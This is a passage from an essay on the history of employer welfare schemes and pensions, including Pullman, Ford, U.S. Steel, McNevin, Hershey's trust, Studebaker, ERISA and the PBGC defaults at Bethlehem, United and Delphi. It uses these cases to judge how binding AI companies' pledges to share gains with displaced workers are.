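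The court disagreed. The site was only a few miles from Chicago, so private builders and shopkeepers would have come once the factory opened. The judges were willing to assume the company's motives were good, but they held that it was against public policy for one corporation to own a whole town's streets, schools and homes. CBS News reports that the court ordered the company to sell all its non-industrial property, including the houses, and that the sales didn't take place until 1907, when residents got the first option to buy.

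It took an official who was neither a worker nor a tenant to break up the arrangement. His case was based on the limits of the company's powers, not on the tenants' complaints about rent.

### Ford's five-dollar day

In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay its workers five dollars a day, about twice what many of them had been earning. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, published by the museum that Henry Ford founded, explains that this was a profit-sharing plan. A worker earning $2.30 a day kept that wage, and received the other $2.70, more than half of the five dollars, as a share of profits only if he met the company's requirements.

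The conditions covered a worker's life at home. Ford set up a Sociological Department whose investigators, according to The Henry Ford's account, visited workers' houses, checked their bank deposits and monitored their children's school attendance. They also looked for divorce filings. Ford wanted to ensure that his employees, many of them recent immigrants, would not squander the money.

Conditions like these reduce what a benefit is worth. As a rough illustration, suppose a worker had a 10% chance of failing the inspection. His expected share would fall from $2.70 a day to $2.43. If he would also have paid 50 cents a day to keep the investigators out of his house, the plan would be worth $1.93 a day to him, less than three quarters of the advertised amount. He also had to worry that the company might tighten its standards, since it wrote the rules, judged whether he had met them and kept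 the money if he hadn't.

Still, the plan had one large advantage over a pension. A worker who qualified got his share with his wages, so he could see within weeks whether Ford was paying and could leave if it stopped. But this did not protect him against inflation. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so by 1920 five dollars bought about half as much as when Ford announced the plan.

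Ford's reasons for paying high wages matter to anyone who hopes other companies will be as generous. One common explanation is that high wages pay for themselves because people work harder or quit less often. Raff (2009), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, finds this explanation implausible for Ford and argues that the company was sharing its unusually large profits under the threat of collective action by its workers. If Raff is right, the workers got the money through bargaining power, which most people displaced by AI will lack.

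A fund for displaced workers might also need conditions, such as proof that someone has lost work. But a test that outsiders can check, such as a fall in taxable income, would intrude on applicants much less than a judgement about how they live.

### Pensions as gifts

Early company pension plans promised workers money in old age but denied that anyone was entitled to it. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later a U.S. Supreme Court justice, attacked them in *Our New Peonage*, published in The Independent in 1912. His main example was U.S. Steel's plan, which took effect in 1911 and covered employees with at least twenty years' service who stayed until retirement. Under its terms, the plan "constitutes no contract and confers no legal rights upon any employee". The company could dismiss a worker at any time before he qualified. Even after he retired, a board with no worker members could stop his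 pension for misconduct or any other cause it thought sufficient.

The twenty-year requirement alone would have ruled out most people. If each worker has a 10% chance per year of quitting or losing the job, only 12 in 100 will last twenty years. At 5%, 36 in 100 will.

Brandeis called this "a form of strike insurance". A man of fifty with fifteen years' service would think hard before joining a strike, because he stood to lose his old-age income as well as his job, and other employers were reluctant to hire men of his age. One employer boasted that its pension had "bought from the employee the right to leave us". Employers answered that they paid the full cost of the pensions and could attach whatever terms they liked. Brandeis replied that a pension was in substance part of the wage, or else an ordinary business cost, like the depreciation of a machine.

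#### McNevin's $52.54

New York's courts had already taken the employers' side. In *McNevin v. Solvay Process Co* (1898), Justice Follett described a pension fund that a Syracuse manufacturer had created out of its profits in 1892. Each participant had a passbook showing the sums the company had credited to him. When the company dismissed McNevin in 1895, his passbook showed $52.54, perhaps six weeks' pay for a factory worker at the time. The fund's trustees, who were also the company's trustees, refused to pay him. Their minutes gave "shirking" as the reason for his dismissal. At trial, the company called no witness to support this, and McNevin won.

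The appeals court reversed the decision by three votes to two. Follett held that the rules settled the case. They described the credits as gifts that remained the company's property until it paid them out, and they gave the trustees power to decide every question without appeal. He reasoned that a giver may choose the terms of a gift, and that this gift was incomplete. He added that if workers owned the credits, their creditors could seize them, which would defeat the purpose of the fund.

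Justice Green, dissenting, pointed out that McNevin had signed the rules and promised to work loyally and never to use the company's secrets against it. Because the company had received something of value in exchange for its promise, the promise was a contract, even if it was called a gift. The company's own lawyer had admitted as much. Green also thought courts should be reluctant to read a contract as making one side the final judge of its own obligations.

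New York's highest court upheld the majority's decision. A few years later, in the New York Appellate Division's *Dolge v. Dolge* (1902), workers with a somewhat similar plan claimed against the assets of their bankrupt employer and got nothing, because the firm had never set a fund apart. McNevin's employer had credited money to a fund and still owed him nothing, so setting money aside doesn't help a worker who has no right to it.

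Under Green's reasoning, the wording of a pledge matters less than what the company got in return. This reasoning might help Anthropic employees who pledged shares to get the company's match, but members of the public would probably lose even under the dissent.

#### Morris and Company

Workers who paid into a fund themselves had a stronger claim, but using it could hurt their retired colleagues. Morris and Company, a Chicago meatpacker, ran a pension fund to which its employees contributed. In 1923 the company sold out to its rival Armour, which offered many of the employees jobs on condition that they join Armour's pension fund and make back payments to catch up with its existing members. To make those payments, they withdrew their contributions from the Morris fund with interest, as its rules allowed.

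The withdrawals left the fund with about $320,000 for some 400 pensioners. That was $800 each, enough for about 14 months at the existing rate of payment. The pensioners could not go to work for Armour, and nobody had a clear duty to refill the fund. Some of them sued. A newspaper report of the time, *Pensioners Sue Armour Packing*, describes their claim that money had wrongly left the fund and their request for a new trust fund to meet their needs.

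This was in effect a run on a bank. The active workers had a definite right to a sum of money and exercised it first, so the pensioners could claim only what was left. A pledge to share one fund among several groups can fail in the same way unless it specifies who is paid first.

#### A better plan that never started

Brandeis wanted employers to buy each worker an annuity from an insurer or a savings bank. The annuity would pay a yearly income in old age, and the worker would own it and keep it when changing jobs. Failing that, he wanted employers and workers to share both the cost and the management of a pension fund.

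In May 1909 the Massachusetts legislature passed a law allowing the Boston and Maine Railroad to set up a fund of the second kind. Employees and the company would pay equal amounts, each side would choose three trustees, and those six would choose a seventh. Anyone who stayed until retirement would have an absolute right to a pension. Those who left early would get back only their own contributions, a term the employees' committee accepted reluctantly.

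Three weeks later the legislature allowed another railway, the New Haven, to take control of the Boston and Maine. The New Haven's managers opposed the plan, and it was still not operating when Brandeis wrote in 1912. The right was well drafted, but no worker could claim it until the company's directors voted to start the plan. Anthropic's Fund is at a similar stage, as it still has no governance structure.

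#### The Depression

The Depression of the 1930s put pressure on all these schemes. Lizabeth Cohen's *Making a New Deal* (1990), a history of industrial workers in Chicago, describes people who had come to expect help from their employers and who turned to unions and the federal government when that help disappeared. Warren describes a similar case at John Morrell and Company, a meatpacker in Ottumwa, Iowa. Its welfare programmes, which began in 1922, never met its workers' needs or expectations, and the company's attempt to create an industrial "family" ended in October 1937, when the workers voted for a union to bargain for them.

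Sanford Jacoby's *Modern Manors* (1997) follows several large companies, including Kodak and Sears, that kept their welfare programmes and modernised them. These firms generally had steadier sales than steelmakers or carmakers, and they were determined to keep unions out. As at Pullman, the benefits lasted where the employer still had its own reason to provide them.

### Hershey's trust

Milton Hershey was as paternalistic as George Pullman. He built a town around his chocolate factory in Pennsylvania, with a bank, a department store, a theatre, a hospital and homes for many of his workers. But he put most of his fortune into a trust for a school. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), an appeals ruling with the trial judge's opinion attached, traces the trust to 1909, when Hershey and his wife Catherine endowed a school for orphans. In 1918, after her death, he added the controlling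 shares of the chocolate company.

Hershey kept a good deal of influence because he owned the trust company that managed the shares, which he left to the school's trust when he died in 1945. But neither he nor anyone else could any longer change the purpose of the money at will. In the 1960s the trustees needed a court's permission to build a hospital. By the late 1990s the trust had built up about $750 million more income than the school seemed likely to need, and its managers asked a court to let them spend some of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children. The judge refused because the Hersheys had not intended the money for that.

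#### The attempted sale in 2002

In 2002 the trustees decided to sell Hershey, which they could do because the trust held 77% of the shareholder votes. Hershey stock made up 58% of the trust's assets, so they had a sensible reason to spread the risk. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion (Fortune, 2016). About 6,200 people in the town worked for Hershey (Convenience Store News, *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*), and many feared that a buyer would close plants.

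Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the local court that supervises charitable trusts to step in. On 4 September its judge, Warren Morgan, barred the trustees from agreeing to any sale while he considered the case. He reasoned that a sale would be irreversible, that it would probably lead to job losses, and that the school already had ample money. The appeals court upheld his order two weeks later, and the trustees gave up the sale. They also promised to seek court approval before any future sale, ConfectioneryNews' *Hershey Trust bows to pressure over future sale* (2002) reported. In October Morgan ordered them to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any plan to sell the controlling stake, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

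Judge Pellegrini dissented on appeal, noting that the trust deed gave the trustees control over investments and that he could find no law making the attorney general a co-trustee. The intervention also had a political side, since Fisher was running for governor. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Sitkoff and Klick, 2008) tracks the share price, which jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell back to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Shareholders, including the school's trust, lost much of what investors would have paid for control. In 2016 Sitkoff, a Harvard law professor, was still complaining that the trust, which by then had more than two thirds of its investments in Hershey, exposed needy children to "needless risk".

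The arrangement has nevertheless lasted. In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from Mondelez, and Fortune (2016) noted that the trust, which then held 81% of the votes, could have blocked any sale.

#### Who had a right to the benefit

Hershey's school kept its money because Hershey had given his shares to trustees who owed duties to somebody else, though the trust also needed a successful business behind it. Pullman's company still owned everything it had provided, and its workers lost part of their pay and got no relief on their rent. Wealth doesn't explain the difference, since Pullman's company had millions in reserve and could have lowered the rents. U.S. Steel's pensioners and McNevin were in the same position as Pullman's tenants.

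The right was narrower than the popular story of a town saving its factory suggests, because Hershey's workers had no claim on the trust and depended on an attorney general who chose to act. Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company* recounts that the school's alumni association, which was not a beneficiary under the deed, went to court after a 2003 change to an agreement on how the trust was run. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later ruled that even the association had no standing to sue.

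By this test, the OpenAI Foundation's stake is closer to Hershey's trust, while Anthropic's Fund, which the company still owns, is closer to Pullman's houses.

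## Is there money behind the promise? Studebaker and the 1974 pension law

Unlike McNevin, the carworkers at Studebaker's plant in South Bend, Indiana, had a pension their union had bargained for, and anyone who stayed long enough had a right to a share of the pension fund. The company had paid about $30 million into the fund, which a New York bank held in trust. But the fund held too little, so when the plant closed, workers under 60 lost most or all of their pensions.

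### Who got what

Studebaker announced on 9 December 1963 that it would stop making cars in South Bend, and more than 7,000 people lost their jobs. The company and the United Auto Workers (UAW) ended the pension plan on 1 November 1964. It had about 10,500 members, and ASPPA, a trade association for pension professionals, gives this breakdown:

| Members | Number | What they received |
|---|---|---|
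| Already retired, or old enough to retire | 3,600 | Full pension |
| Aged 40 to 59, with vested rights | 4,000 | About 15% of what they had earned |
| Everyone else | 2,900 | Nothing |

The Department of Labor's *Studebaker plant closes* gives the retirement age as 60. ASPPA writes that the workers who received nothing all had less than ten years' service, while the PBGC describes them as under 40. The plan required workers to have ten years' service and be at least 40, so a worker could have missed out for either reason.

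The people who got 15% were on average 52 years old, with 23 years' service. Some of them testified at a hearing in South Bend, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unemployment Among Older Workers* (1971). Joseph Meszaros had started at Studebaker at 15 and had 40 years' service when the plant closed. He received $1,296, which he reckoned was about one year's pension. Clarence Hoctel had earned a pension of $75 a month and got about $900, twelve months' worth. A colleague who had turned 65 with only ten years' service would have kept his $25 a month for life.

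The plan spent $21.6 million on annuities from the insurer Aetna, which guaranteed the retirees' pensions. That left $2.4 million for 4,080 younger workers, an average of $600 each. If this was 15% of the pensions they had earned, they were owed about $16 million. The plan then had $24 million to cover vested pensions worth about $38 million, a shortfall of about $14 million. Sharing the money in proportion would have paid everyone about 63 cents on the dollar, but because retirees came first, the younger workers got 15 cents.

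There is a reasonable case for paying retirees first, since a 70-year-old can't easily go back to work. The rule was also in place before the closure. Clifford MacMillan, Studebaker's former vice-president for industrial relations, testified that the plan had included terms for its termination from the start.

### Why the fund was short

When the plan began in 1950, it gave workers credit for the years they had already worked. Without that credit, a man of 60 with 35 years' service would have retired with almost no pension. But nobody had set money aside for those years, so the plan started owing nearly $25 million. Studebaker intended to pay this off over 30 years.

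In 1950 each year of service earned a worker $1.50 a month in retirement. Successive contracts raised the rate, for past as well as future years, to $1.75, then $2.25, and by 1962 to $2.50. The pension for 30 years' service rose from $45 a month to $75. Each increase added to the debt for years already worked, and the contracts of 1953, 1955 and 1959 each gave Studebaker a fresh 30 years to pay, which moved the deadline from 1980 to 1989.

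MacMillan told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that these increases were probably the plan's worst mistake. He compared its progress to the puzzle about a frog that climbs three feet up a well and slides back two.

Both sides probably found the increases hard to resist. A better pension cost a struggling company much less cash that year than an equally valuable wage rise, and union negotiators could tell members they were keeping up with workers at General Motors and Ford. MacMillan described the plan as nearly a copy of the other carmakers' plans, but Studebaker was a much weaker business.

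Mismanagement doesn't seem to explain the fund's shortfall. Chase Manhattan Bank ran the fund under terms that barred it from buying Studebaker stock, and its investments earned about $7 million on top of the company's contributions. Studebaker paid in every year, including $4.5 million in 1958, when it was losing money.

Studebaker also broke no funding rule, because the rules required so little. Merton Bernstein, a law professor who testified at the hearing, explained that an employer had to pay for the benefits its workers earned each year, plus interest on the debt for past service, but never had to repay the debt itself. Contributions were tax-deductible, so the Internal Revenue Service worried more about companies paying in too quickly than too slowly. Bernstein thought Studebaker's 30-year schedule was one of the best in use.

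The workers couldn't collect the missing $14 million from the company either, because it wasn't one of the company's debts. MacMillan testified that Studebaker had agreed to contribute to a fund that would provide pensions, but had never agreed to provide the pensions itself. Studebaker stopped making cars but didn't go bankrupt. It continued its other businesses and became part of a conglomerate called Studebaker-Worthington. One former worker pointed out at the hearing that the stock had more than doubled since the closure, after adjusting for a share consolidation.

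### How a raise can leave workers worse off

Suppose a pension plan owes $60 million, half to retirees and half to people still working, and has the full $60 million. The company then raises everyone's pension by half, including for years already worked. The plan now owes $90 million and is $30 million short. The company will pay off the gap over 30 years at 5% interest, in equal annual instalments of $1.95 million. To keep the sums simple, assume the company pays separately for any new service and retirees continue to hold half of the claims.

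The plant closes after ten years. Most of each early payment went to interest, as with a mortgage, so the company has reduced the gap by only $5.7 million. The plan has $65.7 million to meet $90 million in claims. Retirees come first and receive their full $45 million. The workers, who are also owed $45 million, share the remaining $20.7 million and get 46 cents on the dollar.

Without the raise, the workers would have received $30 million. The raise, which was supposed to benefit them, therefore cost them $9.3 million. The company paid only $5.7 million of the retirees' $15 million gain, and the workers paid the rest. MacMillan similarly said that if Studebaker's benefits had stayed lower, the fund could have paid more people, though those who did best would have received less.

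The result depends on how quickly the company pays for the raise:

| How the company pays | Gap after ten years | What workers get per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | $1.00 |
| Over 30 years | $24.3 million | $0.46 |
| Over 30 years, restarting the schedule after five | $25.2 million | $0.44 |
| Interest only | $30 million | $0.33 |

How much workers receive also depends on how many members have retired. If retirees held two thirds of the claims, workers would get only 19 cents on the dollar under the ordinary 30-year schedule, close to what happened at Studebaker. Shrinking companies tend to have many retirees for each worker and are also the most likely to close.

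### Eleven years to a law

The legal historian Wooten (2001), in *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*, traces the campaign that led to ERISA to 1958, before the Studebaker failure that people often describe as the law's cause. That year the same company ended the plan for its former Packard workers, who got even less than the South Bend workers later did. Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, concluded that the union had to protect its members against underfunded plans. In the early 1960s the union drew up a proposal for pension "reinsurance", so it already had a remedy to put forward when the South Bend plant closed.

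Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana introduced a bill along these lines, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Federal Reinsurance of Private Pension Plans* (1966) reprints. It would have insured a pension of up to half a worker's average wage in his best five years or $500 a month, whichever was less. Plans would have paid a yearly premium of no more than 1% of their unfunded obligations. The bill treated a large benefit increase as a new plan, and the insurance applied to a new plan only after it had been in the scheme for three years. This would have stopped a failing employer from awarding generous pensions and leaving the insurer to pay for them.

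The federal Bureau of the Budget doubted that a 1% premium would cover the cost of the insurance. It would do so only if no more than about 1% of the insured shortfall came due each year, and the government had no good data on how often plans failed. The Bureau also warned that cheap insurance might lead companies with well-funded plans to contribute less. It recommended putting off the bill.

Business groups and most unions opposed the main reforms, as Wooten recounts in a later book on the politics of ERISA. Those running strong companies and well-funded plans probably did not want to pay for weak ones. Jacob Javits, a Republican senator from New York, introduced a pension reform bill in 1967 and made the case to voters with alarming statistics and stories of lost pensions. There were many such stories, since the UAW alone counted 20 plan terminations among its members in 1970.

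President Ford signed ERISA in September 1974, almost eleven years after Studebaker's announcement. The insurance the law created didn't cover plans that had already failed, so it didn't help Meszaros or Hoctel.

### What each part of ERISA was for

Congress wrote the vesting rules for people who lost a pension because they left or were laid off too soon. Carl Demorest had spent more than 23 years at C. G. Conn, an instrument maker in nearby Elkhart, where he assembled trombones. When he lost his job in 1971, at 47, he understood that he would get no pension. About three quarters of workers in pension plans had some form of vesting by then, but Bernstein reported that vesting usually took at least ten years. The typical white woman in her late forties had been in her job for 4.4 years. Bernstein quoted an insurance executive who had advised employers to "set the vesting at a point where it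 doesn't cost you anything".

ERISA let employers choose among schedules for when workers gained a right to their pension. The simplest gave workers a full right after ten years of service, whatever their age. Congress cut this to five years in 1986, which was still longer than the one year Bernstein had wanted.

The minimum funding rules replaced the interest-only standard that had let employers put off repaying their pension debts indefinitely. Each year an employer had to pay for newly earned benefits and repay part of what it owed for past service. The 1974 act gave employers 30 years to pay for a benefit increase and 40 years to pay off debts that existing plans already had. Studebaker's payments might well have met these rules, although the company could no longer have restarted the schedule for old debts whenever it raised benefits. Congress has since shortened these periods.

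ERISA also requires employers to keep pension assets in trust, for the exclusive benefit of plan members and their families, so that neither the employer nor its creditors can take them. Studebaker's fund was already in trust, which protected the $24 million it held but did not cover the $14 million shortfall.

A trust can still lose money if the people in charge of it have other interests. Bernstein testified that a company could legally use its pension fund to buy stock in businesses it hoped to take over. It could also give the fund a factory instead of cash, then rent the factory back. ERISA imposed fiduciary duties to prevent these abuses. Whoever controls a plan's investments must act prudently and solely in the members' interests, and is personally liable for losses caused by failing to do so. The act also bans most deals between a plan and its sponsor, and generally bars a defined-benefit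 plan from putting more than 10% of its assets into the employer's stock and property.

Many Studebaker workers did not know that their pensions depended on the size of the fund. MacMillan said both the company and the union had tried to explain this, but admitted that people still felt the company had pledged them a pension. ERISA addressed this confusion with reporting and disclosure rules, which the law firm Carlton Fields describes as a way to help employees understand their pension finances.

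The PBGC's insurance was meant to protect workers like Hoctel, who had a vested right to money that the fund didn't have. In 1974 it covered up to $750 a month, ten times his pension. Employers at first paid $1 a year for each plan member, however underfunded the plan was, so the Budget Bureau's worry about cheap insurance still applied.

To discourage employers from leaving their debts to the insurer, Congress also made them liable when they ended an underfunded plan. The employer had to reimburse the PBGC for the benefits the agency covered, up to 30% of the company's net worth, a cap that Congress later removed. Before ERISA, an employer could limit its liability to the money in the pension fund, as Studebaker did. Under the new rule, a company with a net worth of more than about $46 million would have had to pay Studebaker's entire shortfall. The rule is much less useful when a company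 is bankrupt and has no net worth left, and large pension defaults continued after 1974.

If ERISA had been in force in 1964, the 4,000 workers who received 15% of their vested pensions would probably have received all or nearly all of them. The insurance and the employer's liability would have done more to protect these workers than the funding rules. Workers with less than ten years' service would probably still have received nothing.

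### Did the law drive pensions away?

No American employer has to offer a pension, and critics of ERISA argue that the duties it imposes led many to stop. The share of private-sector workers in a defined-benefit plan fell from about 38% in 1980 to 20% in 2008, and is roughly 10% today. Most employers that offer retirement benefits now use 401(k) plans or similar accounts instead.

The critics describe a plausible mechanism. Before 1974 an employer could offer a pension and abandon it if it became too expensive, as Studebaker did. Under the 1974 law, offering a pension could lead to a claim on the rest of the business. It also required an actuary, government filings and insurance premiums, which burden small firms most because they have few members to spread the cost over. The basic premium rose from $1 per member in 1974 to $111 in 2026, far more than inflation. Robert Clark and Ann McDermed's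 *The Choice of Pension Plans in a Changing Regulatory Environment* (1990) blamed the move away from defined-benefit plans mainly on regulation.

The timing suggests that the 1974 act was not the only cause of the decline in defined-benefit plans. Some employers ended their plans soon after it passed, but the number of plans rose from about 103,000 in 1975 to about 175,000 in 1983, then fell to about 49,000 by 2000. Many of the new plans were tiny ones that doctors and other professionals set up largely to save tax, but the number of active workers in defined-benefit plans also rose, from about 27 million to 30 million by the early 1980s. If regulation caused the later fall, much of the effect must have come from rules that Congress added in the 1980s, including stricter limits on tax-deductible contributions and a tax on employers that took surplus money out of their plans.

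Pension coverage had also begun to fall short of expectations before ERISA. It grew from 21.2 million employees in 1960 to about 30 million in 1970, according to figures ASPPA cites from Ford's signing statement. In 1964 a cabinet committee expected coverage to grow by about 1.4 million people a year, but Bernstein found that new plans were adding only 700,000 to 800,000.

Economists have proposed several other causes for the shift away from defined-benefit pensions. These pensions were most common in large, unionised manufacturing firms, and employment moved elsewhere. Alan Gustman and Thomas Steinmeier, in *The Stampede Toward Defined Contribution Pension Plans* (1992), attributed about half of the shift to such changes in where people worked. Employers also gained an alternative in the 401(k), which Congress created in 1978 and which spread after the tax authorities issued rules for it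 in 1981. It suited people who changed jobs often, and its cost to the employer was predictable. Later, longer lives and lower interest rates made lifetime pensions more expensive, while new accounting standards made shortfalls more visible to investors. By the 2000s even large, profitable companies such as IBM were freezing their plans, so workers kept the benefits they had earned but could earn no more.

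State and local governments offer a rough comparison because ERISA doesn't cover their pensions. About three quarters of their employees still take part in a defined-benefit plan, and many of those plans are badly underfunded. That fits the critics' argument, since employers free of ERISA's duties kept promising these pensions. But governments also have more unionised workers, can raise taxes and rarely face competitors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law.

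ERISA and the rules that followed it probably sped up the decline, particularly among small employers, but changes in jobs and the arrival of the 401(k) would have caused much of it anyway. Some of the lost coverage was also worth less than it seemed. Before 1974, the count of workers with pensions included people like Demorest, who spent decades in a plan and expected to get nothing from it.

### What this means for voluntary pledges

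AI companies don't have to make gain-sharing pledges, just as employers don't have to offer pensions. A law that made pledges binding might therefore lead to fewer or smaller ones. Recipients could still be better off. In the earlier example with invented failure rates, a pledge of 100 due in thirty years was worth about 22 if the company could back out and 74 if it couldn't. A binding pledge of 30 would therefore be worth about as much as a revocable pledge of 100. Recipients would gain even if companies halved their pledges, but not if most companies pledged nothing.

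ERISA deals with this problem by letting employers decide whether to offer a pension and setting minimum terms for those that do. Its rules work partly through the tax system, since employers must meet them to get a pension's full tax advantages. Congress could do something similar for gain-sharing pledges, but a tax deduction may be a weak incentive. Anthropic gets no deduction for its Public Benefit Fund until shares move to a public charity, so it could avoid such rules for years by delaying the transfer.

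The move to 401(k) plans suggests a cheaper way to bind a company. Employers that no longer wanted to guarantee an income for life were still willing to put money into workers' accounts and give up any claim to it after a few years at most. They seem to have been avoiding an open-ended debt more than the expense of contributing. A company could likewise hand over a fixed number of shares at the outset. It would owe nothing more even if the shares lost value, so it would have less reason to resist a binding transfer, but the recipients would bear that risk.

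Such a fund can still end up like Studebaker's if it promises people fixed amounts. The value of Anthropic's Fund fell from $94 billion to $74 billion in the stock's first days of trading. If it had committed $90 billion in grants to displaced workers on the first morning, it would soon have been $16 billion short. If it had then paid applicants in order of application, those whose jobs disappeared last would have borne the whole loss, much as Studebaker's younger workers did. A fund that offers each person a percentage of whatever it holds can't become underfunded in this way. If a fund does promise fixed sums, it should add the money for any increase on the day it announces the increase.

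## What happens if the company fails or is sold? Pensions after 1974

After ERISA, a company that could afford to make up a pension shortfall could no longer end its plan and leave workers with the loss, as Studebaker had. But the largest pension defaults in American history came after the law passed, at companies that had run out of money. Bethlehem Steel, United Airlines and the car-parts maker Delphi left pension shortfalls totaling about $21 billion. The PBGC expected to cover about $16 billion of that, leaving workers and retirees to lose about $5 billion.

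### How a company hands over its pension plan

A company with a fully funded plan can close it by buying annuities for everyone in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit Reductions to Participants in Delphi Pension Plans* (2026) describes two other routes for an underfunded plan. The company can ask to hand the plan to the PBGC, which is called a distress termination, or the PBGC can start the process itself, which is called an involuntary termination.

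For a distress termination, the company must give workers, retirees, unions and the PBGC at least 60 days' notice and then pass a legal test. A company in Chapter 11 must convince the bankruptcy judge that, if it kept the pension plan, it could neither pay its debts under a reorganisation nor stay in business afterwards. Being more profitable without the plan isn't enough. A company that is liquidating also qualifies. A company outside bankruptcy can apply to the PBGC, but must show that it would otherwise have to close or that its pension costs have become unreasonable solely because its workforce has shrunk.

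Every business in the same corporate group has to pass one of these tests, so a rich parent can't shed the pensions of a poor subsidiary. The company also can't use this procedure to break a union contract. It has to reach a deal with the union or persuade the judge to set the contract aside.

If the fund can't cover the insured benefits, the PBGC becomes the plan's trustee. Workers stop earning pension benefits, and the agency takes over the fund's assets and pays retirees an estimated amount each month until it works out the final amounts. That took an average of 4.4 years, according to the PBGC's *2025 Annual Report*.

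The agency pays no more than its legal maximum, which falls steeply for people who retire early. Bradley Belt, then head of the PBGC, gave an example in his Senate testimony of 7 June 2005. A Bethlehem steelworker retired at 50, after 30 years of work, on a pension of $3,600 a month. That was about the maximum for a 65-year-old, but the limit at his age was a third as high. About six months after he retired, the PBGC took over the plan and cut his pension to about $1,200.

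The PBGC then claims the whole shortfall from the company and the rest of its corporate group. If the group has positive net worth, the agency can secure part of this claim with a lien of up to 30% of that amount. It can also place a lien on the company's assets once missed contributions reach $1 million, but it can't complete this lien after the company files for bankruptcy. Most of the claim is therefore usually unsecured, and Belt told the senators that the agency generally recovered "only pennies on the dollar".

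The PBGC often ends a pension plan without the company asking it to. The PBGC's *Protecting Benefits* reports that the agency handled 157 terminations of underfunded plans in 2002 and started the vast majority of them itself, mostly because the employer had gone out of business. The agency also ended the plans at Bethlehem, United and Delphi, where waiting could be expensive for it because insured benefits could keep growing while the bankrupt company paid nothing in. Congress changed this in 2006 for later bankruptcies, so the guarantee now stops growing on the day the company files.

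### Three defaults

The table uses estimates from around the time of each takeover. The last two rows are calculated from the others and from the size of each plan.

| | Bethlehem Steel (2002) | United Airlines (2005) | Delphi (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the plans | About 95,000 | Over 120,000 | Almost 70,000 |
| Shortfall | $4.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Part the PBGC expected to cover | $3.7 billion | $6.6 billion | $6.0 billion |
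| Loss to workers and retirees | $0.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion, before top-ups |
| Money in the fund per dollar owed | 45 cents | 42 cents | About 50 cents |
| Paid after insurance, per dollar owed | 92 cents | 81 cents | About 92 cents |

#### Bethlehem Steel

Bethlehem's plan had more than five retirees for every active worker. IPE, a pensions magazine, reported over 67,000 people drawing pensions, 15,000 former employees waiting to draw theirs, and nearly 13,000 still at work. The PLANSPONSOR article *PBGC Takes On Its Biggest Liability Yet* (2002) reports that the plan held $3.5 billion against $7.8 billion in promised benefits.

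Bethlehem was negotiating a sale to International Steel Group and wanted the PBGC to wait. The agency refused. It calculated that waiting until Bethlehem had laid off its workers would add between $500 million and $1 billion to the claims, according to PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Puts a Wrench in Bethlehem, International Steel Merger*. Many steel plans paid an early pension to workers who lost their jobs in a shutdown, and employers seldom set money aside for this.

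International Steel bought Bethlehem's mills in 2003 for about $1.5 billion, without taking on the pension debts. A year later, International Steel's owners agreed to sell the whole business for about $4.5 billion, including the former mills of LTV, another bankrupt steelmaker. The steelworks had been worth saving, but most of the value went to owners who had made no pension promises.

#### United Airlines

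United's pension default was the largest in American history and caused the largest loss of earned pensions. Belt (2005), in *Testimony of Bradley D. Belt*, told a House subcommittee that the airline's four plans held about $7 billion against $16.8 billion in promised benefits. Losses averaged about $26,000 per member but varied widely. Pilots were hit hard because they had large pensions and at the time had to stop flying at 60, when the insurance limit was below $30,000 a year.

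United's unions still had some bargaining power because the airline needed their members. The pilots' union received $550 million in notes from the reorganised company after agreeing not to fight the termination. The PBGC settled for notes and stock with a face value of up to $1.5 billion, so part of what it recovered depended on how well United did without its pension debts.

#### Delphi

When General Motors (GM) spun off Delphi in 1999, it promised to top up the pensions of members of three unions, including the UAW, who were moving to the new company, if Delphi's hourly plan ever failed. Salaried staff, who had no union to negotiate for them, got no such promise.

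Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, and GM followed in June 2009. The PBGC ended Delphi's pension plans that July. By then, creditors were about to foreclose on Delphi's assets, according to *Delphi Pension Plans* (2011), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The PBGC recovered only about 6% of the shortfall from Delphi, which GAO found was within the normal range for large failures.

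In both the hourly and salaried plans, just under half of the retirees whose cases the PBGC had reviewed by June 2011 had lost part of their pension to the insurance limits. GM's top-ups covered about 60% of the people in the hourly plan and nobody in the salaried one, so two people who had worked in the same factory and lost the same amount could end up with very different incomes.

GM could have tried to drop the top-ups in its own bankruptcy. A federal inspector general later concluded that GM honoured them because it needed the UAW to approve its restructuring. Delphi's other former employees had no colleagues still working at GM who could hold up the restructuring. The salaried retirees sued and lost, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear their case. That July, the House passed a bill to restore their pensions, at an estimated cost of $912 million over ten years, but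 the Senate never voted on it. Similar bills were pending in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How a failing plan could look healthy

In 2002 United reported that its ground workers' plan was 104% funded. When the plan ended in 2005, it had 32% of what it needed. Bethlehem reported 85% for the year its plan ended, but GAO's *Private Pensions* (2005) puts the true figure at about 49%. (The PBGC's 45% uses a somewhat different measure.) The rules allowed both companies to report the higher figures.

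Companies compared their pension plans' assets with a figure called current liability. The law let them spread changes in the value of those assets over five years and discount future pensions at an interest rate averaged over the previous four years. When share prices and interest rates fell together after 2000, the averages still reflected the earlier, higher levels.

Suppose a plan owes a single payment of $100 million in 15 years. At today's interest rate of 5%, it needs $48 million now. Its investments were worth $50 million for three years, $40 million in the fourth, and $30 million now, so it is 62% funded. The rules let it discount at an older rate of 7%, which lowers its reported debt to $36 million. They also let it report the five-year average value of its investments, which is $44 million, but cap that figure at 120% of the market price, or $36 million. The plan can therefore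 report that it is 99% funded.

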